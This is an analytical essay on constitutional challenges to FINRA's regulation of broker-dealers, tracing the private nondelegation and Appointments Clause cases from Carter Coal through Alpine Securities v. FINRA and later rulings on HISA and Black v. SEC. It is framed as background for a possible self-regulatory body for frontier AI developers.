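# Constitutional challenges to FINRA and what they mean for a self-regulator of frontier AI

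## How private bodies came to regulate brokers, and the constitutional limits on them, to 2018

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes binding rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business because most brokers may not lawfully trade without FINRA membership. Firms that FINRA has disciplined argue that the Constitution does not let a private corporation hold this much power. Their argument gained a wider audience in 2026, when people in industry and government proposed a similar body for the developers of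 the most capable AI models.

### From the exchanges' own rules to FINRA

American brokers made rules for one another long before any federal agency did. Philadelphia merchants began trading bank stocks and government securities in a coffee house in 1790. Two years later, after a panic in New York, twenty-four New York brokers signed the Buttonwood Agreement. They promised to trade exclusively with each other and to charge a commission of at least a quarter of one percent, according to López-Bermúdez's *Between Contract and Command* (2025). By 1817 the New York group had a constitution, and it fined or excluded members who broke its rules. No statute backed these rules, and a broker who disliked them could trade in the street or in a coffee house, where most trading took place well into the 1830s.

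The crash of 1929 ended the purely private arrangement. Congressional hearings showed that the New York Stock Exchange had investigated market manipulation poorly, and in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 Congress required exchanges to register with the new SEC and police their members under its oversight. These requirements did not cover the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with one another. Dealers there formed voluntary bodies in 1933 and 1936. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), the Commission and the industry's leaders generally agreed from that experience that an association needed official legal status to regulate. The Maloney Act of 1938 provided that status by letting associations of dealers register with the SEC, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the regulator of the over-the-counter market.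 Congress chose this approach partly to save money, because it expected direct regulation to need many more SEC offices and staff. It also expected direct regulation to produce "a minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law".

A body that both serves and polices its members has an obvious conflict of interest, as the SEC has always acknowledged. Its study of 1961 to 1963 found that SROs tend to protect member firms and that their regulatory work falters without continued pressure from the Commission. Congress responded with the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975*, which kept the system but gave the SEC more control over it. Under the amendments, a change to an SRO's rules takes effect only if the SEC approves it or the statute otherwise permits it, and the SEC may on its own initiative "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules already in force. Defenders of FINRA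 rely heavily on that phrase.

Congress' *Public Law 98-38* (1983) required brokers to join a registered securities association unless they traded solely on an exchange to which they belonged, and it let the SEC grant exemptions. López-Bermúdez argues that FINRA's authority over its members rests largely on contract, since each firm applies to join and agrees to obey the rules. Firms do formally agree, but their consent is rather thin because a firm that refuses cannot lawfully do most of the business it wants to do. López-Bermúdez also treats expulsion as an exercise of quasi-governmental power that calls for fresh review by the SEC or a court.

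FINRA was formed in July 2007, when NASD and the New York Stock Exchange merged their regulatory arms. Firms that belonged to both had faced two overlapping rulebooks. The merger was a private transaction that NASD's members voted for and the SEC approved. No statute created FINRA, and that fact has considerable legal importance.

### How FINRA works

FINRA's board has twenty-two seats: ten for industry members, eleven for public members with no ties to the industry, and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry members, with three representing small firms, one mid-size firms and three large firms. No government official appoints any director, though the SEC can remove one on limited grounds, such as a violation of law. FINRA receives no taxpayer money and is funded almost entirely by fees and penalties from member firms. In *Kim v. Financial Industry Regulatory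 Authority, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put the membership at roughly 3,400 firms, with 624,000 people working under FINRA's rules.

Under the U.S. Code's section *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, FINRA sends the SEC the text of a proposed rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the SEC publishes the proposal for comment. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the securities statutes and the SEC's own regulations, and disapprove it otherwise.

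The SEC's review of FINRA's rules has two weaknesses. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved, a provision Congress had not included in 1975. And some changes (new fees, interpretations of existing rules, administrative matters) take effect as soon as FINRA files them, after which the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. So a critic can point to rules that bind brokers although no commissioner voted on them. A defender can answer that the SEC could have stopped any of these rules and can still rewrite them.

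In disciplinary cases, FINRA acts first and the SEC reviews afterwards. FINRA's enforcement department decides whom to investigate, what to charge and what sanction to seek. A hearing panel under a separate Office of Hearing Officers then tries the case and issues a written decision, typically nine to twenty-one months after the complaint. The losing party can appeal within FINRA to the National Adjudicatory Council. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, notes that this appeal suspends the sanction.

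After the internal appeal, the firm has thirty days to apply to the SEC for review. Under the 1975 amendments, applying does not in itself suspend the sanction, so the firm has to ask the SEC for a stay, and the SEC must keep a quick procedure for such requests. The SEC decides the matter afresh (de novo) and may take new evidence. It must set the sanction aside unless it itself finds that the firm did what FINRA accused it of, that the conduct broke the rules, and that FINRA applied those rules consistently with the purposes of the statute. It can also cancel or reduce a sanction it considers excessive. The firm may appeal the SEC's decision to a federal court of appeals, but FINRA may not appeal if the SEC rules against it.

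The disciplinary case against Eugene Kim, the broker who sued in *Kim*, illustrates the ordinary pace and stakes. FINRA first asked him for documents about a private share offering in January 2020, filed its complaint in July 2023, and sought a $30,000 fine and the return of about $16,000 in profits. Both sides expected a hearing in 2024. FINRA also has an expedited proceeding, in which an expulsion took effect before the SEC could review it. That difference in timing became the central issue in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*.

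### When a private body may hold regulatory power

The oldest constitutional objection to private regulation of brokers is the private nondelegation doctrine, which comes from two cases about coal. In its modern form, a private body may exercise regulatory power given by statute only if a government agency keeps the final say.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger part of the coal industry, by agreement between producers and miners, fix wages and hours for the rest. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests could conflict with those of the competitors they were regulating. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine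 Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), reasoning that the boards "function subordinately" to the agency, which had authority and surveillance over them and itself determined the prices.

The cases differ in who had the final say before a price or wage became binding. FINRA's rulemaking closely resembles the arrangement in *Adkins*, except for the missed-deadline provision. Its enforcement is less similar, because the coal boards proposed prices and the agency decided, whereas FINRA investigates, charges and sanctions on its own, and the SEC reviews the result afterward. *Adkins* concerned price lists, so it does not really answer whether such later review makes a prosecutor "subordinate".

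Judges disagree about whether the doctrine comes from the Due Process Clause or the separation of powers, as the District Court in *Kim* noted. On the due process reading, the problem is self-interest, because one competitor regulates another, so having more public than industry members on the board helps the regulator's defense. On the separation-of-powers reading, the problem is that federal power has left the government, and the makeup of the board does little to help. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine too rarely to settle the question.

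### Officers of the United States, and corporations that count as government

Different limits apply to people inside the government. Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates "officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, where Congress had let its own leaders choose most of the voting members. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, and that Congress could not choose such people itself.

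*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) applied the Appointments Clause to the SEC's administrative law judges. These judges held continuing posts, took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions, but SEC staff had selected them, not the commissioners. The Court held that the judges were officers, so their appointment by staff was invalid. It ordered a new hearing, before a different adjudicator, for Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of the judges had found liable. FINRA's hearing officers do much the same work in similar cases.

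But Lucia's judge worked for the SEC. Nobody in that case had to ask whether the judges belonged to the federal government at all, and for FINRA's hearing officers this is the first thing to settle. The usual test comes from an unlikely dispute about a billboard. Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put up a political display at Penn Station in New York, and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, turned it down because of its politics. He sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Congress had declared in Amtrak's founding statute that the company was not a government agency, and the court of appeals relied on that. In the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the justices reversed: Congress cannot release a body from the Constitution by labelling it private. They held that a corporation is part of the government, for purposes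 of individual constitutional rights, when the government

- creates it by special law,
- does so to further governmental objectives, and
- retains permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all of these conditions, and the President appointed six of its nine directors. In 2015, in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*, the Court extended the conclusion from individual rights to the separation of powers.

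FINRA mostly fails this test. Two private organizations merged to form it, and the government appoints none of its directors. It does further governmental objectives, though it also does things outside the SEC's mandate, such as running qualification exams for brokers. The District Court in *Kim* concluded that FINRA was probably not a government entity, and Kim had conceded most of the facts. The court was only denying a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide the question.

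### The accounting board

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled on a board that Congress had created in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to police the firms that audit public companies. According to the opinion, Congress modelled the board on private SROs such as the New York Stock Exchange. It made the board a nonprofit corporation and provided that its members were not government employees for statutory purposes, which allowed it to pay its chairman $673,000 a year. The board wrote auditing standards, inspected firms, and could fine a firm up to $15 million or permanently revoke its registration. Willfully breaking its rules was a federal crime. Unlike an SRO, the board was created by statute, and the SEC appointed all five of its members.

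An accounting firm under investigation, Beckstead and Watts, sued together with the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged. The Court let them sue at once, reasoning that nobody should have to incur a sanction to test a law. All sides accepted that the board was part of the government under *Lebron* and that its members were officers under *Buckley*. They could hardly have done otherwise, since Congress had created the board by special law to enforce federal law and a federal agency chose every member. Because of this concession, the justices never had to decide the constitutional status of a privately created, privately appointed regulator such as FINRA. The opinion does contrast the board, as a "Government-created, Government-appointed entity", with the SROs, and the *Kim* court took this as support for treating FINRA as private. It is some support, but the Court mentioned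 the SROs only in passing and did not rule on their status.

The deciding issue was the removal power, the President's power to dismiss those who carry out the laws. The SEC could remove a board member only after a formal hearing, and only for willfully breaking the law, willfully abusing authority, or failing without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. The parties agreed that the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The commissioners' protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Nobody asked the Court to reconsider that precedent in 2010, but the Court later took it up again in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

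Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, accepted one layer of protection from removal but not two. With one layer, the SEC could dismiss a board member at any time, so it would be responsible for whatever the board did, and the President could hold the SEC to account for it. With two, a President who believed that a board member was neglecting his duties could do nothing about it. The commissioners would decide whether there was good cause to remove the member, and the President could not dismiss them merely because he disagreed with their decision, so nobody accountable to the voters would be responsible for the board.

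The government replied that the SEC also controlled the board through its budget, rules and sanctions. Roberts answered that the SEC could not supervise individual members if it had to "destroy the Board in order to fix it", and that it had no effective power to start, stop or alter a particular investigation. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority overrated the power to dismiss. He argued that a President's practical control depends more on budgets, working relationships and politics, and that a technical regulator has good reason to be independent. Roberts replied that this argument has no stopping point. At oral argument, the government had been unwilling to concede that even five layers would be too many.

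Congress had taken the strict standard for removing board members from the statutes on private exchanges, and the same standard protects FINRA's directors. The Court observed, without deciding the point, that a standard suited to limiting government control over private bodies may not suit officers who exercise executive power.

The challengers wanted the whole board abolished, but the Court struck down only the restriction on removing its members. It left the rest of the statute standing because the board could work without the restriction and nothing showed that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could dismiss at will. This remedy also defeated the challengers' argument that board members were principal officers, who need the President's nomination and the Senate's consent. An inferior officer is one whose work a superior directs and supervises, and once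 the SEC could dismiss the members at will, they had a superior. The SEC counted as a "department" because it is a freestanding part of the executive branch, and the commissioners together counted as its head, so the SEC could continue to appoint the board.

### Private or governmental

These cases let a challenger attack FINRA whether it is private or governmental, as Kim's complaint and others of the time did. If FINRA is private, the challenger can argue under *Carter Coal* that a private corporation is prosecuting people under federal law, and can put them out of business, without the SEC directing the prosecution. If FINRA is governmental, its hearing officers look like the judges in *Lucia*, and no President, court or department head appointed them. Its directors would also have the protection from removal that the Supreme Court struck down in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

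The two attacks rest on opposite premises, but a challenger can plead them in the alternative and needs to win only one, while FINRA must defeat both. FINRA can do so by being private under *Lebron* and subordinate under *Adkins*. It can be both because the *Lebron* test depends on who appoints the directors and the *Adkins* test on who controls the output. More SEC review strengthens the second defense without weakening the first. According to the District Court, no court had held FINRA or its relationship with the SEC unconstitutional as of October 2023.

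The challengers' best answer is that *Lebron* does not settle the matter. They can argue that if the power someone exercises makes him an officer, it should matter little who employs him. Otherwise, Congress could escape the Appointments Clause by handing federal enforcement to a corporation it did not create. The *Kim* court found no case that applied the clause to a private body in this way. It also thought that doing so would be absurd in practice, because a company might need one privately chosen board for its private business and another, chosen by the government, for the rest.

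A constitutional defect in FINRA's structure would also be harder to fix. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court could fix the accounting board's structure by striking down a restriction on removing its members, because the SEC already appointed them. Nobody in government appoints FINRA's directors or hearing officers, so striking down the same restriction would not solve the appointment problem.

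## Alpine Securities v. FINRA, 2022 to 2024

### The firm and its fees

Until 2018, Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, was one of the largest clearing firms in the United States. Clearing firms settle trades for other brokers and their customers, and Alpine mostly cleared microcap stocks, the shares of very small companies. By April 2018 it had lost the partner firms whose credit let it settle large volumes with little capital of its own. It was also paying heavy legal bills in an SEC lawsuit over its reports of suspicious trading. The lawsuit ended in a $12 million penalty. Alpine decided to give up most of its retail business, and in August 2018 it replaced its $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase.

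Customers complained, and FINRA brought charges in the summer of 2019. Because of the pandemic, the nineteen days of hearings were spread over twenty months. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2022), a hearing officer and one panelist from the industry found that Alpine had taken cash and securities out of customers' accounts to cover the new fee. It had also bought hundreds of their holdings for a penny each, saying they were worthless. Alpine answered that it wanted the fee to make inactive customers close their accounts, not to raise money, and that it had given them notice. In some months the only notice was a fee schedule at the back of the account statement. When FINRA announced the decision, it said that most of the customers whose money Alpine took did not know the fee existed.

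The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to pay $2,310,234 in restitution. It also issued a permanent cease-and-desist order against the fees and commissions it had found unreasonable. Alpine appealed within FINRA. Under FINRA's rules, the appeal automatically suspended the expulsion and the restitution but not the cease-and-desist order. Alpine could have taken that order to the SEC but chose not to. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025) ended the internal appeal three years after the panel's decision.

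In April 2023, after receiving reports that Alpine was still charging the forbidden fees, FINRA's enforcement department opened an expedited proceeding. The department counted over 35,000 breaches of the order, worth more than $4 million to Alpine, and asked for immediate expulsion. Alpine did not dispute that it had charged the fees, but argued that the order had no force while its appeal was pending. Under a FINRA rule, however, such an order stays in force during an appeal.

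A firm in an expedited proceeding has no right to the internal appeal that would otherwise suspend an expulsion. A sanction that the ordinary process had delayed for a year could therefore take effect within weeks.

In both cases, FINRA accused Alpine of breaking only FINRA's own rules, not the federal securities law that it must also enforce against its members. This later became an argument in FINRA's favor.

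### An injunction refused, then granted

Alpine and a sister firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, had sued FINRA in a Florida federal court in October 2022. The United States joined the case to defend the securities statutes. Once the expedited proceeding began, Alpine asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop FINRA while the suit went on. The Florida judge transferred the case to Washington, where it arrived two business days before FINRA's scheduled hearing.

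A court deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm in the meantime, the hardship to each side and the public interest. On 7 June 2023 Judge Beryl Howell (2023) refused the injunction in *Scottsdale Capital Advisors Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*. She found that FINRA was probably private, for much the same reasons that the *Kim* court gave four months later, and Alpine's lawyer conceded that he knew of no case holding otherwise. The claims that apply only to government bodies, including the Appointments Clause claim, were therefore unlikely to succeed. Howell also rejected the private nondelegation claim, because the SEC can review any FINRA decision afresh and every court to consider the question had upheld the arrangement. Her discussion of that claim did not address what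 happens to an expelled firm before the SEC finishes its review.

Howell did agree with Alpine on irreparable harm, because of *Axon v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court had decided five days before FINRA opened the expedited proceeding. Axon, a maker of police equipment, faced an antitrust case before the Federal Trade Commission and argued that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The Court let Axon take this claim to a federal district court without waiting for the agency to finish. It reasoned that being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is a "here-and-now injury" that no later appeal can undo. Howell concluded that Alpine's constitutional claims were therefore enough to show irreparable harm, no matter how unlikely they were to succeed.

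She still thought that Alpine had largely brought the harm on itself, and she gave more weight to the customers who, according to FINRA, were still paying the fees. She warned that an injunction would encourage violators "to race to district court" with constitutional claims whenever FINRA tried to enforce its orders.

Howell had refused to halt the expedited proceeding, but a month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, halted it until the court could hear Alpine's appeal. Two of the three judges voted for the order, *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2023), issued on 5 July. The order contains almost no reasoning, but Judge Justin Walker explained his vote.

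Walker wrote that FINRA's hearing officers are "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges in *Lucia*. The SEC can review FINRA's decisions, but it could also review those judges' decisions, and the Supreme Court still held that the judges were officers. Walker thought it would be odd if Congress could cure the defect in *Lucia* by moving the same judges into a private company. But he called this only a "serious argument" and said fuller briefing might change his mind.

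The court refused FINRA's request to lift the injunction, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra ‘looks forward’ to defending enforcement authority in court*. When Eugene Kim made similar claims that summer, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted the Alpine injunction but did not grant him one.

### Why FINRA could not expel Alpine on its own

A new panel heard the full appeal in February 2024, with Walker the only judge remaining from the previous year's panel. The private regulators of futures trading and horse racing had filed briefs supporting FINRA, as had the securities exchanges.

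In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, decided on 22 November 2024, all three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for herself and Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, assumed without deciding that FINRA is private, as FINRA maintains, and asked whether the SEC had enough control over it.

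She reasoned that an ordinary private club can expel a member without involving the government because the member can carry on elsewhere. A broker expelled from FINRA has no such alternative, because federal law requires brokers to belong to a registered association and FINRA is the only one. FINRA's power to shut a firm out of the industry therefore comes from Congress, and under the private nondelegation doctrine a government agency must keep "ultimate authority to approve, disapprove, or modify" what FINRA does with it.

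In an expedited proceeding, this authority gave the SEC little practical control. The expulsion would take effect at once, and Alpine would have to close. If the SEC concluded months later that FINRA had been wrong, it would be restoring the membership of a firm that no longer did business. Such review, Millett wrote, "will almost always be too little too late". In practice FINRA alone would have decided whether Alpine could stay in the industry, and the majority held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that this was unconstitutional. The majority also held that Alpine faced irreparable harm because it would have to close before any review.

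FINRA responded that an expelled firm can ask the SEC for a stay. The majority looked at how long that takes. In one case the SEC granted an interim stay within two business days. In others it took two weeks and three months to rule on a request, and one full review lasted more than two years. A broker that cannot trade may well not survive three months, and the SEC does not have to act before the expulsion takes effect.

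When the SEC rules on a stay, it makes a provisional judgment about the firm's chances of winning and the harm on each side. It does not decide whether the firm broke the rules or deserves expulsion. If it refuses the stay, the firm closes because of findings that no government official has adopted. The court therefore required "full review by the SEC of the merits". An automatic stay that lasted until the SEC decided the case would meet that requirement, but faster rulings on stays would not.

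Under the injunction, FINRA may also expel Alpine if the deadline for seeking SEC review passes and Alpine has not sought it. So the majority required an opportunity for government review before the sanction takes effect, not a government decision in every case. This is a fairly modest requirement, and it involves the government much less than in *Adkins*, where the agency set every price itself.

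### The limits of the ruling

The ruling is narrow in four respects. It is preliminary, because the court predicted from an early record that Alpine would probably succeed and left the final answer to the district court. It covers only expulsions that take effect before SEC review, not lesser sanctions. It applies only to firms, and the court noted in a footnote that a bar on an individual may be different, because a person can take other work during an appeal but a firm that exists to trade securities cannot. Finally, FINRA may still expel firms, even through an expedited proceeding, as long as the SEC can review the decision first. Millett wrote that "nothing in our opinion questions the constitutionality of enforcing an expulsion order" once the SEC has affirmed it.

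Fines and censures fall outside the ruling because a firm can usually stay in business while the SEC reviews them. If the SEC disagrees with FINRA, it can cancel the penalty and leave the firm roughly where it was, so it still has the final say. This distinction is practical and may be hard to apply in borderline cases. A very large fine or a long suspension could close a small broker, as expulsion would, if it took effect before review, and the decision does not settle how courts should treat such a penalty. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the result depends in part on Alpine's unusual situation and that later challengers may face less extreme sanctions.

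Alpine had also dropped several claims before the appeal, including one to a jury trial under the Seventh Amendment. Five months before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Supreme Court had strengthened that kind of claim in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, holding that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. Because Alpine had dropped the claim, the D.C. Circuit did not consider whether *Jarkesy* applies to FINRA.

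### The hearing officers and *Axon*

Alpine asked the court to stop the expedited proceeding altogether, arguing that nobody in government had appointed the hearing officer. The majority refused without deciding whether the Appointments Clause applies to FINRA. Once FINRA could no longer expel Alpine before SEC review, Alpine faced only a hearing in the meantime. The majority held that taking part in a hearing is not irreparable harm, even if the hearing officer's appointment later proves invalid. *Lucia* offers some support for this, since the remedy for an invalid appointment in that case was a new hearing.

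*Axon* was the obvious obstacle because the Supreme Court had written there about "here-and-now" injury. The majority read *Axon* as a case about jurisdiction, meaning which court may hear a structural claim and when. The justices had to explain why the company could sue before the agency finished, but they did not have to decide whether it should get an injunction, which requires a separate showing of irreparable harm.

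Walker read the case more broadly. He reasoned that if no later appeal can repair the injury of appearing before an illegitimate decision-maker, the injury is irreparable, which is all this part of the test requires.

Walker seems to have the better argument about the wording of *Axon*, and Howell had read it the same way while ruling against Alpine on nearly everything else. But under Walker's reading, anyone who raised a structural objection to a regulator would automatically satisfy the irreparable-harm requirement, so more would depend on a judge's early guess about the merits. The majority's reading avoids this, but it means Alpine may have to defend itself in a proceeding that a court later declares void.

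### Judge Walker's broader objection

Walker agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine on its own, but he thought the constitutional problem began much earlier. The SEC does not control FINRA while it investigates, prosecutes and judges a firm, and reviews the case only after the firm has gone through the proceeding. Walker regarded this as executive power over "a company required by law to put itself at FINRA's mercy", and argued that only the President and officers accountable to him may exercise it. He would have enjoined the whole proceeding under the private nondelegation doctrine. He also reached the Appointments Clause claim the majority left open, and concluded that the hearing officers were probably officers whom the government must appoint.

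Howell recounts in a footnote the history of Alpine's sister firm, Scottsdale, which illustrates his concern. FINRA began investigating Scottsdale in March 2015 over the sale of unregistered securities. FINRA's panel and its appeal body both ruled against the firm, but the SEC set aside their findings in September 2021. FINRA's defenders can fairly cite this as proof that SEC review is more than a formality. Still, Scottsdale spent six and a half years under investigation and prosecution before any government body decided that the case against it failed.

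In his 2023 statement, Walker wrote that the government controls FINRA's enforcement, with "little to no room for private control", and that FINRA has no prosecutorial discretion. In 2024 he instead emphasized how much FINRA does without the SEC. Tight government control supports the claim that the hearing officers are federal officers, while loose control supports the claim that the delegation to a private body is unlawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the government approves the rules and FINRA picks the targets. But picking targets is prosecutorial discretion, so at least that part of the 2023 statement is hard to defend.

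The majority replied that private associations have always investigated and disciplined their own members, and that Congress did not need to lend them government power to do so. It pointed out that New York traders agreed in 1791 to shut out anyone who broke their auction rules, and that exchanges went on disciplining their members without federal supervision for more than a century.

Millett added that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine. Some of those rules, such as the duty to observe "high standards of commercial honor", are almost word for word the ones that its predecessor, NASD, adopted in the 1930s and 1940s. FINRA's panel also applied to Alpine a guideline dating back to 1943 that treats commissions above five percent as unreasonable.

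History supports the majority well on discipline, but much less well on compulsion. Early brokers could leave the exchange and keep trading, which modern brokers mostly cannot do. The majority accounted for this difference in expulsions by requiring SEC review before the legal ban takes effect. But firms also comply with FINRA's demands for documents under threat of that ban, and the practice of voluntary exchanges is a weaker precedent for that.

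The reply about FINRA's own rules would carry less weight if FINRA accused a broker of violating the securities statutes, which it has the power and duty to enforce. FINRA's rules are also not entirely private, because the SEC approves most of them and can rewrite any of them. According to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review*, another law firm's analysis, the significance of that approval is one of the questions the court left open.

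Walker's argument is strongest on investigation and prosecution, because even if the SEC later corrects the outcome on review, the firm does not get back the years it has lost. *Free Enterprise Fund* gives him some support because the Supreme Court was troubled there by the SEC's lack of control over particular investigations. But that ruling concerned removing members of a government board, not the private nondelegation doctrine.

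The majority has the stronger position on remedies. FINRA can meet the majority's objection by delaying expulsions until the SEC has had a chance to review them. Meeting Walker's objection would require government officials to direct investigations and appoint the people who hear the cases, which would leave little of the self-regulation that Congress chose in 1938. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further than the majority had, but the justices declined to hear the case (InvestmentNews, *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*, 2025).

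## Court rulings on FINRA and on presidential control since 2025

The Justice Department had urged the Supreme Court not to take Alpine's case. It called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won relief on its private nondelegation claim, according to the law firm Venable's commentary *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The case was also still at the preliminary stage, and no court had finally decided Alpine's claims. The Court declined to hear it on 2 June 2025, without ruling on the merits or setting a precedent. That left the 2024 injunction in place and returned the case to Judge Howell.

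AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA has since amended its rules so that an expedited expulsion cannot take effect before SEC review. The amendment removed the one feature of FINRA's process that an appeals court had found probably unconstitutional, so challengers now mostly have to contest the ordinary process.

### Private bodies that advise and private bodies that prosecute

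Later that month the Court did decide a private nondelegation case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It concerned a fund that uses money from telecommunications carriers to subsidize telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poor households. Every quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate carriers pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued among other things that the FCC had given its power to raise money to the company.

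The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated the company as an adviser, because the FCC appoints its directors, it must follow the FCC's policies, and its estimates are not binding until the FCC approves them. On this reading, the agency may leave the preparatory work to a private company as long as it keeps the power to decide. Under the FCC's rules, an estimate even counts as approved if the FCC takes no action for fourteen days. The ruling should therefore help FINRA defend the similar provision under which its own proposed rules count as approved if the SEC misses a deadline.

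The decision helps FINRA less on enforcement, because the case was about estimates rather than prosecutions. The FCC also chooses the company's directors, while the SEC does not choose FINRA's.

The closest parallel to FINRA's enforcement is in horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce safety and anti-doping rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it, much as the SEC supervises FINRA. Racing associations and several states sued, and three federal appeals courts considered the law. The Sixth Circuit describes the rulings in an opinion reprinted in the states' *HISA Petition Appendix* (2026). All three courts accepted the rulemaking arrangement, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the law against the nondelegation challenge. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions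 because the authority could enforce federal law "without the FTC's say-so".

On 30 June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider in light of that decision, according to TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA Other Steps Remain*. In December 2025 a unanimous Sixth Circuit upheld the law again. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit still disagreed. On 11 June 2026 it again upheld the rulemaking provisions and struck down the enforcement provisions, according to Thornton's *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions* (2026). It held that Congress had given a private entity executive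 power without adequate federal oversight, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

Both courts accept that the private body must be subordinate to the agency, but they disagree about when the agency has to be in control. For the Sixth Circuit, it is enough that the FTC has final authority over the outcome. The Fifth Circuit also objects to what the authority does before the FTC gets involved, which is close to Judge Walker's objection to FINRA. *Consumers' Research* does not obviously settle the disagreement, because it concerned a fee estimate, which involves nothing like an investigation.

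FINRA would have some counterarguments even in the Fifth Circuit. The SEC can bring its own cases against brokers, and FINRA depends on the SEC to collect fines through the courts because it cannot do so itself. When the Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law, it cited decisions approving the SEC's arrangement with SROs, though it conceded that private enforcement of a federal scheme "appears to cut against the grain".

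Three states have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (TDN, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go*). The Justice Department responded in August 2026. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. A Supreme Court ruling on that petition could also decide much of FINRA's case.

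### *Black* and *Smith*

In March 2026 two federal courts ruled on challenges to FINRA's disciplinary process within three days of each other. Both opinions contain passages that help FINRA's critics, but neither court ruled against FINRA.

Frank Black owned Southeast Investments, a broker in North Carolina. FINRA brought charges in 2015, fined him and his firm, and barred him for life. He appealed in May 2019 to the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and the bar stayed in force for the more than four years the appeal took. In December 2023 the SEC lifted the bar, reduced the fines from $146,000 to $73,500 and sent part of the case back, partly because FINRA had produced evidence late. FINRA dropped that part in 2025. The 2024 *Alpine* ruling might not have helped Black, because it covered only the expulsion of firms.

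Five weeks before the SEC's decision, Black had sued FINRA and the SEC. He claimed that FINRA's officers were not properly appointed, that Congress had unlawfully delegated power to FINRA, and that he was entitled to a jury. In *Black v. SEC* (2026), decided on 24 March, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina agreed that all three were structural claims that *Axon* allows district courts to hear. But *Axon* lets a court stop an ongoing proceeding, and the SEC had closed the last part of Black's case eight days earlier. The judge therefore held that he had no jurisdiction and that Black should take his claims to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. He acknowledged that he would have had jurisdiction a couple of weeks before. The district had also lacked the resources to decide the case until the previous December.

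He added that he found "the entirety" of Walker's opinion in *Alpine* persuasive, and quoted its conclusion that FINRA's arrangement violates the Constitution. This passage is not binding, because he had already found that he could not decide the case. But it shows that Walker's view has support outside the D.C. Circuit, and the four-year bar illustrates that view better than anything in Alpine's own case.

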